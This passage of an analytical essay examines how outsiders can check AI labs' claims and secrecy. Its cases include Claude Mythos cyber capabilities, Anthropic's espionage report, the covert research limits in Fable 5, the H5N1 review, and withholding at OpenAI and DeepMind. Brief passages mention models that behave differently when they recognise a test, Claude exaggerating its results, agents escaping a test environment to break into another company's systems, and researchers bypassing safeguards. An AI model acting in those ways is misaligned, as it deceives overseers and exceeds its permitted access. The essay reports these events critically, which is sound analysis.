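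The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the tester sends the same question 300,000 times with minor changes, the trials are not independent and the bound is of little use. Attackers also don't pick questions at random. An attacker who finds one phrasing that defeats a safeguard can use it every time, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the safeguard will stop attackers. A white-box search for weak points is usually a better way to test for this than more random trials. And if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in one, even a perfect test record is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

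### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not release to the public, so the public could not test the abilities the company described. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks, called exploits. The researchers wrote that they had found thousands of flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity, and that Anthropic engineers with no security training had set it a task overnight and woken up to a complete exploit. They also reported that the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when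 they repeated the experiment.

The company withheld the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. That was a sound reason, but withholding them left outsiders very little to check, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that it made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Only selected partners and official testers had even the black-box access that Cen and Alur treat as the minimum. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a commentator who complained that it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

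Benchmark scores were not much easier to check. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Anyone could rerun the test on Opus 4.6, but rerunning it on Mythos Preview required access to that model. In a later system card, Anthropic put Opus 4.6 at 74%, which would shrink the gap from 16.5 points to about 9 if the score for Mythos Preview stayed the same.

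#### Exploiting flaws

The claim about exploits held up best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had access to the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, of an industrial system.

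These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

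Ten attempts can show that a model can do a task, but ten failures are poor evidence that it can't. Every other model AISI had tried on the second simulation had failed all ten times. By the exact version of the formula above, a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 26%.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the scores came from the developers, so this was only partly an independent check, but it agreed with AISI's findings.

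The review also explained why some sceptics had reported that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Several of the published scores belonged to the earlier of two versions, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received the other version, which was much stronger. People who can't run a model themselves may not know which version a score describes.

#### Finding flaws

It is much less certain that the model was a major advance in finding flaws. Within weeks, two security firms tried to match Anthropic's published examples using models that anyone could obtain.

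For *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times on each of five cases that the software's maintainers had already fixed, the only ones outsiders could inspect. Opus 4.6 found the same flaw in every run on three cases, and GPT-5.4 did so on two. Both models got only part of the way in the remaining two cases. Vidoc told the models which file to examine, information that someone searching for an unknown flaw would not have, and it did not try to reproduce the full exploits.

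In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models only the piece of code that contained the flaw. On Anthropic's best-known example, all eight models spotted it. A reader then pointed out that one of them also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Fort retested six models three times each on both versions. All of them caught the real flaw, but only one reliably recognised that the repaired code was safe. The first result was therefore less impressive than it had looked, because a tool that flags both versions is not much use. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools, as does Vidoc, and both concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model.

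The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world, provided a more realistic trial. They had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than those tools. By contrast, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the partner programme, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

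Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose after the launch, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. Epoch AI judged the model to be perhaps as good as an elite researcher, with fewer false alarms than its predecessors, but left open how much better it was at finding flaws for the same money. That position is more defensible than that of the security expert Bruce Schneier, who flatly denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the model was better at finding flaws than other models.

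If older models could find the same flaws, the case for restricting this one is weaker, but Anthropic could reply that it worried more about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described this skill as the company's main concern, and it is the ability that outside tests best support. Even for this task, early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 suggested that people still had to direct the models and validate their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

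#### Counting flaws

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws became easier to check as reviewers worked through them. By 22 May, reviewers (nearly all from six outside security firms) had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The ratings had looked more dependable in April, when Anthropic reported that its contractors had given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases.

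By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, which also counts flaws found by its other models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. So there were thousands of real flaws, although the firms were working for Anthropic and the dashboard does not show how many Mythos Preview found.

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired 629 of them. A week later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software flaws, put the number marked as fixed at 217. The firm also counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and questioned how the share of valid findings could be so high. The share is high partly because Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend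 to fix it. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it, which may explain some of the difference in the number of fixes. Outsiders can't resolve the remaining questions, because most entries in Anthropic's public ledger contain little more than a code that conceals the finding until its disclosure date.

Some findings may never become public. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing of Mythos had revealed flaws in classified systems, which nobody without a security clearance can confirm.

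### The espionage report

Outsiders could eventually check most of the claims about Mythos Preview, because testers could run the model again and maintainers could confirm the flaws. A past incident is harder to check because someone else holds the records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator or response team called in afterwards typically has only a system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the company's cooperation for anything more. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, even the outside investigators OpenAI let in could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

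Anthropic had already faced this problem in November 2025, when it published a report on what it called the first known spying campaign run largely by AI. It said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions.

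Several security researchers objected that they could check none of this. When a security firm reports an attack, it normally publishes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files the attackers used. Other organisations can then search their own networks for them, and rival analysts can judge whether the firm has blamed the right group. Anthropic's report included no such indicators and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that defenders could do nothing with the report, and that the attackers' techniques were standard and already detectable with existing tools. Critics also suspected that the report was an advertisement, because it presented Claude as both a powerful tool for attackers and the means of defending against them.

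Anthropic's caution has some merit. Victims often don't want to be named, and the attackers' instructions to Claude could have guided imitators. The company said it had informed the affected organisations and the authorities, who could compare its account with their own records. The report also included details that a pure advertisement would have left out, such as Claude exaggerating its results and claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

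But these reasons don't explain everything that was missing. Publishing addresses and file traces is routine because it helps defenders, and they are not instructions for an attack. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The error was large, and no reader could have checked the figure against the logs. Readers also can't check the estimate of 80 to 90%, which depends on what counts as a unit of work and on how often a person stepped in. An investigator with the session logs could count those interventions and publish the total without revealing any of the attackers' instructions.

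## Who decides what is too dangerous to share?

Anthropic investigated the espionage campaign, wrote the report and chose what to leave out of it. Outsiders might have disagreed with that choice even if they could have checked every fact. Two people can agree that a model helps engineers train other models faster, but disagree about whether that is a reason to keep it from a university. Tests can measure the speed-up, but deciding whom to refuse also requires judging how much risk is worth taking, and for whose benefit.

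The objection is that a lab makes this judgement about its own product, with no appeal, and can gain whichever way it decides. Releasing a model brings in customers, and withholding a method slows down rivals. The objection applies even to an honest lab, just as a judge should not hear a case about her own company, however fair she is. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepted that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful people facing hard problems. Writing about a decision that Anthropic made in June 2026, he was bothered most that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

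### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to the public. When Fable's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic explained these filters in its launch announcement but described another safeguard only on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

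Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, preserved the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's help with "frontier LLM development" (LLMs are large language models). Its examples were pretraining pipelines (which feed text to a model during the main stage of its training), systems that spread a training run across many chips, and chip design. Fable would still answer such requests, but less well and without notifying the user. To weaken the answers, Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training.

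Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders could not check the estimate, because the people affected would not know they were affected.

In the same passage, the company explained that it feared "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well safeguarded, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict people who ignored the terms.

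Elsewhere in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy therefore did not yet treat the model as dangerous on the grounds of automated research, and staff had used it extensively before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the document in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, saw a tension between these conclusions and Anthropic's restrictions on other people's research. The two positions are compatible, because a model could help rivals a good deal without doubling anyone's pace. But Anthropic was restricting others' research at a level of ability it considered acceptable in its own.

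### Three complaints

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Fable would help with Alzheimer's research until it reached the AI part, and then become "a bit dumb". According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the open-source startup Prime Intellect took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

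Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued for open science in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He agreed that few users would trigger the limits on AI research, but thought those few mattered because they help people outside the frontier labs understand AI, which he considers essential to keeping it safe. He could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the idea was bad, the model made an ordinary mistake or the company interfered. Lambert accepted the filters on hacking and biology, which he found strict but consistent. He asked why Anthropic had not built a similarly visible filter for AI research, and concluded that the limits had more to do with protecting its lead.

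Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried about the credibility of safety claims in general. He wrote that "secret sabotage" gave much more weight to the argument that labs use safety as hype to justify monopoly, which is different from accusing Anthropic of wanting a monopoly. Labs ask the public to take many restrictions on trust, including some with far better evidence. When a lab cites safety to justify a measure that also hampers competitors, people have more reason to doubt the other restrictions too.

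Jeremy Howard, who had cautiously supported OpenAI's delay in 2019, attacked the logic of the policy. In posts that Willison reproduced, he argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up AI research should restrict itself first. The lab with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would then stop advancing, and no single lab would pull away. He argued that Anthropic had chosen the reverse, which would keep the frontier moving and increase the imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want to slow this research down himself, but was describing what a lab that does should do.

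Howard's proposal would not work as neatly as he suggested. A rival that caught up could use the borrowed model to get ahead, and the frontier would move again unless the new leader also bound itself. Anthropic had also explained why it would not hold back alone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company thought the world should have the option of slowing down, but only if everyone did, because otherwise the "least cautious" developers would catch up. This is a fair reply to Howard, but it assumes that Anthropic is more cautious than the developers it was holding back, and Anthropic had made that assessment itself.

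### What the reversal changed

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday evening, the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that programmers who connect to Fable directly would get a refusal with a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

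The company also explained why it had hidden the limits, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, which shows them where the boundary is. To withstand this, the filter has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden requests, so it also blocks many innocent ones. A hidden filter can be narrower, which mattered to Anthropic because it had wanted to release the model quickly with few false alarms.

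Mowshowitz thought this reasoning was sincere but its conclusion unacceptable. He judged that hidden limits affecting 0.03% of requests, if they made people worry about interference in 3%, would be far worse than a visible switch to a weaker model in 0.3%, even though the switch would happen ten times as often. But he defended the restriction itself, arguing that a company may reasonably refuse to let its product help build competing ones. By his account, Anthropic had said it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, who can easily replace a banned account.

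The change lets researchers see when Fable has refused a request, so they can reword it, complain or go to another company. It also caused more false alarms, as Anthropic had warned. One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The other filters were oversensitive too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a downgrade after the question "What is protein?", though Fable answered it normally a day later.

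But Anthropic still decides what counts as frontier development, and it can use its best model for work it restricts others from doing with it. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusal. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter took the same view in *Behold Mythos!*, comparing the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. The comparison assumes that helping someone build a frontier model is as harmless as helping someone write a word processor, which Anthropic disputes.

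Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the policy, and public anger then got it corrected in about a day and a half. However, the public can only challenge decisions that a company discloses. If Anthropic had not disclosed the limits, users would have found it very hard to detect them from the answers alone. Users still have to take the company's word for which model answered them, unless it offers a technical proof.

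### The case for letting developers decide

Developers have advantages in deciding what is too dangerous to share. They know their models best because they trained them, used them for weeks before release and have seen the logs of how customers use them. They can also act within hours. A public body would have to acquire the same knowledge, and would probably depend on the developer to provide it.

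The strongest evidence that no public body was ready came three days after Fable's release. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the department's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

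According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government's order to withdraw the model followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code. If this is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over capabilities that were available in other models. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, since most of the models are on sale.

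The department lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Secretary could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass of this kind.

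Anthropic's complaint about the order resembles its critics' complaint about the hidden limits. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's public statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. Researchers had wanted something similar from Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in the article, was unsympathetic, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

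The government's order shows that a company does not always make the final decision. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the government forced it to. But the order could only remove access, so it did not help researchers whom Anthropic's filters had blocked.

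None of the developers' advantages quite justifies giving them the final say. An OpenAI employee pointed out in the dispute over GPT-2 that knowing a model well is different from knowing what people will do with it. Speed is a good reason to let a lab block something at once, but someone else could review the block a month later. If no public body is ready, that is a reason to build one, or to ask a panel of outsiders in the meantime. A lab could agree to follow such a panel's advice without waiting for a law to create a regulator.

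### The unilateralist's curse

Defenders of restraint often cite *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. One of its examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details are soon widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and is often the one who has made a mistake.

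Suppose five labs have each discovered the same harmful method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten labs, it would be about 65%.

A lab that thinks a finding is probably safe has a reason to hesitate if other labs have the same finding and are withholding it, because their silence is evidence that they see a danger it has missed. This is a good argument for restraint, but it requires each lab to trust its own judgment less. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that the members of such a group share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. If they can't, each should defer to what the group would probably decide.

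The benefit depends on the rule the group adopts. In the table, each lab is also assumed to have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless finding dangerous.

| Rule for publishing | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a harmless finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five labs may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

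Giving every lab a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most fearful lab then decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognised this, and noted that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can spoil a project. Majority voting keeps the chances of wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding work each below 1%. Letting any single lab publish, or any single lab veto, almost rules out one of these mistakes but makes the other 41% likely.

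These figures hold only if the labs' mistakes are independent. If all five used the same flawed test, they would be wrong together 10% of the time, and voting would not help. A shared interest has a similar effect. Five companies that each profit from keeping a training method away from newcomers could vote unanimously to withhold it and still be wrong. The vote would be more reliable if some of the voters had nothing to gain from withholding the method.

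The curse therefore gives little support to what Anthropic did in June. As far as the company has disclosed, it did not pool its judgement with other labs or the researchers it was restricting. Customers it turned away could also try another lab's model, so the restriction gave no more protection than the most permissive competitor's policy.

### A board for bird flu

Biologists had already tried giving such a decision to outsiders. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. The teams sent their papers to Science and Nature. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the National Science Advisory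 Board for Biosecurity for advice.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. The journals were willing to wait, but wanted the government to find a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

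The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, so it looked less deadly than members had feared. The board had also heard more about how the mutations could help with surveillance. Nobody had found a workable way to share the details only with selected scientists, partly because of laws on exports and on public access to government records.

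Critics attacked the board from both sides. Many flu researchers thought the board had too few members who knew the virus, and that its original advice was futile because Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers of the March meeting to produce the result they got. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research and ran the board's office, denied this. The board's members had no product to sell, but they relied for information on an agency with a stake in their decision.

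Even so, the board gave the authors and their critics a kind of review that researchers did not get from Anthropic before the Fable limits took effect. People outside the laboratories weighed the danger, gave reasons, recorded their disagreement and changed their advice when the evidence changed. But the review was slow. The two papers appeared in May and June 2012, more than six months after the review began. The best open-weight AI model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed one, so a board working at that pace would often still be deliberating when someone else released a model that could do the same thing.

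## Can a safety reason be told from a commercial one?

The bird flu researchers wanted to publish, so they had no reason to exaggerate the danger of their work. An AI company that wants to keep a result secret may have such a reason, because secrecy can also protect its sales or reputation.

### GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld many details of how the model was built. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave pages of exam results and a long account of the model's risks, but omitted its size, hardware, computing budget, dataset and training method. The report attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying which reason applied to which detail.

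Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker in interviews, telling Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly due to competition. Another Fortune (2023) article quoted him saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. The same article suggested that OpenAI might also fear lawsuits. Models learn from large amounts of other people's work, and a company that lists its training data helps potential plaintiffs find out whether their work was used.

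OpenAI gave safety as a reason to publish less two years before it had a commercial product. In its 2018 charter, quoted in *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), it predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". But OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it would need a great deal of money, and within a year it had set up a company that could take investors.

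Outside researchers had to guess at what OpenAI had left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) speculated that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. OpenAI did say it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The plan was reasonable, but OpenAI named no advisers in that passage and set no date.

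### AlphaFold 3

The motives are easier to separate in the case of AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Nature published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the program's code, although DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, scientists could use it only through a web server, which at first accepted ten requests a day. The server was free, but its terms ruled out commercial use. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not try the program on new drug candidates. Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun off from DeepMind, was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

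Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for Nature, repeatedly asked for the code and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine other scientists wrote to the journal in protest, and more than 1,000 people had signed their letter by the end of May. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in nearly plain language, but the scientists estimated that turning it into a working program would take months.

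Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity was one of the factors the journal considers when it decides whether authors must share code. She was describing general policy and did not claim that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous. DeepMind's own explanation was commercial. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, as saying that the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

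DeepMind's biosecurity assessment gives little support to the idea that the code was too dangerous to publish. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) reported that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the program could be "safely released". They judged that it did not materially raise the risk compared with other tools that anyone could get. The only biosecurity limit they described was that the server would block a small number of viral protein sequences, mainly as practice for screening requests to more powerful models later.

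A defender could say that this assessment accompanied a release on DeepMind's own server, where the company can screen requests, and that nobody can screen what people do with a downloaded copy. But soon after the protest began, DeepMind promised to give academics the whole model, including the weights, within six months, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought the weights were dangerous. So the missing code and the ban on commercial use were commercial decisions, and the blocked viral sequences were a biosecurity measure. The fixed list of molecules was probably commercial too, since it kept other companies from using the server for the work that Isomorphic does.

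Johnson contrasts this with AlphaMissense, a 2023 DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. DeepMind published the source code and withheld only the parts of the model that raised a safety concern, stating in the paper that it did so to prevent unsafe uses. An outside biosafety expert had helped assess the decision.

DeepMind kept its promise about AlphaFold 3. But in February 2026 Isomorphic announced a more powerful successor in a 27-page report and, according to Scientific American, kept the model entirely to itself.

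### Unwelcome results

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that papers DeepMind considered strategic now had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

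A six-month delay is an ordinary way to protect a trade secret. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports a more troubling claim from researchers, that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A company might have a safety reason to withhold a paper on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, because it could help attackers, but it is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding a poor result of its own.

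OpenAI faced a similar accusation that December, when Wired reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in September after complaining in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one colleague had left too. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, and its head reported to OpenAI's chief of global affairs, as Gizmodo noted.

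OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). In a memo after Cunningham left, the company's chief strategy officer wrote that it should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle's *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. The accusation rests largely on four anonymous sources, and people who resign over a dispute give one side of it. But a study of unemployment would not help anyone carry out an attack. If the sources are right, OpenAI withheld findings because they were unwelcome, and it might do the same with findings it can describe as hazardous.

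### How an honest excuse hides bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms that choose what to tell investors. A firm can get away with hiding bad news only if its silence could have an innocent explanation.

If a safety reason could not be told from a commercial one, a standard argument about disclosure might apply to labs that withhold research. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can either reveal their average or say nothing. If only students above 3.8 revealed theirs, people would assume that a silent student had about 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing theirs. Once they did, people would assume that a silent student had about 2.45, so students above that would speak up too, and so on down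 to the worst student. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Real firms stay silent much more often than this. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. If some managers have no news and cannot prove it, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same cause in several later models, where unravelling fails because the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence.

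A hazardous result can provide the same cover. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Dye's model is equivalent to one in which disclosure randomly costs a firm either nothing or an infinite amount. This fairly describes a lab that would never publish a truly dangerous finding but would lose nothing by publishing any other.

Dye's model can therefore be applied to AI labs, although the application is stylised and its numbers are not estimates of what any company does. Assume the following:

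- Outsiders know that the lab has a result, but not what it is.
- The result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (very bad for the lab) to 1 (very good).
- A share *q* of results is too hazardous to publish, however good or bad they are for the lab, and the lab always withholds these.
- The lab cannot lie about a result. It publishes a safe one only if that makes outsiders think at least as well of it as silence would.
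- Outsiders know *q* and understand the lab's incentives, but can't tell which silences are due to a hazard.

The lab will hide every safe result below some cut-off *t*. At the cut-off it gains nothing by either choice, so *t* must equal the value that outsiders assume when they hear nothing, which is the average of everything the lab withholds. Hazardous results are a share *q* of all results and have an average value of 1/2. Safe results below the cut-off are a share (1 − *q*)*t* and have an average value of *t*/2. So

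*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). The lab withholds a fraction *q* + (1 − *q*)*t* of all its results, which simplifies to √*q*. Only a fraction *q* of all its results are hazardous, so the share of withheld results that the lab is hiding for convenience is (√*q* − *q*)/√*q*, or 1 − √*q*.

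| Results that are truly hazardous | Cut-off below which the lab hides safe results | Results withheld in total | Share of withheld results hidden for convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |

If 4% of results are hazardous, the lab withholds 20% of its results, and 80% of those are merely unflattering. As hazards become rarer, the lab withholds less in total, but a larger share of what it withholds is merely unflattering. Adding other acceptable reasons not to publish, such as the effort of writing a result up, has the same effect as making hazards more common. If a quarter of results had an acceptable reason to stay unpublished, the lab would withhold half.

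Outsiders in this model value silence at 0.17, which is correct on average, but they have to treat every silence alike. Truly hazardous results are worth 0.5 on average, so a lab that withholds one for good reasons usually looks worse than it deserves. Honest labs therefore have their own reason to want a way to prove the hazard.

The model assumes that hazard is unrelated to value, which is doubtful for AI because an ability such as hacking is both dangerous and impressive. If hazardous results had an average value of 0.75, silence would look better, and the lab would hide about 20% of all its results for convenience instead of 16%. Real people may also be less suspicious than the model assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders hid unfavourable information and many receivers were not sceptical enough about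 the silence, at least without repeated feedback.

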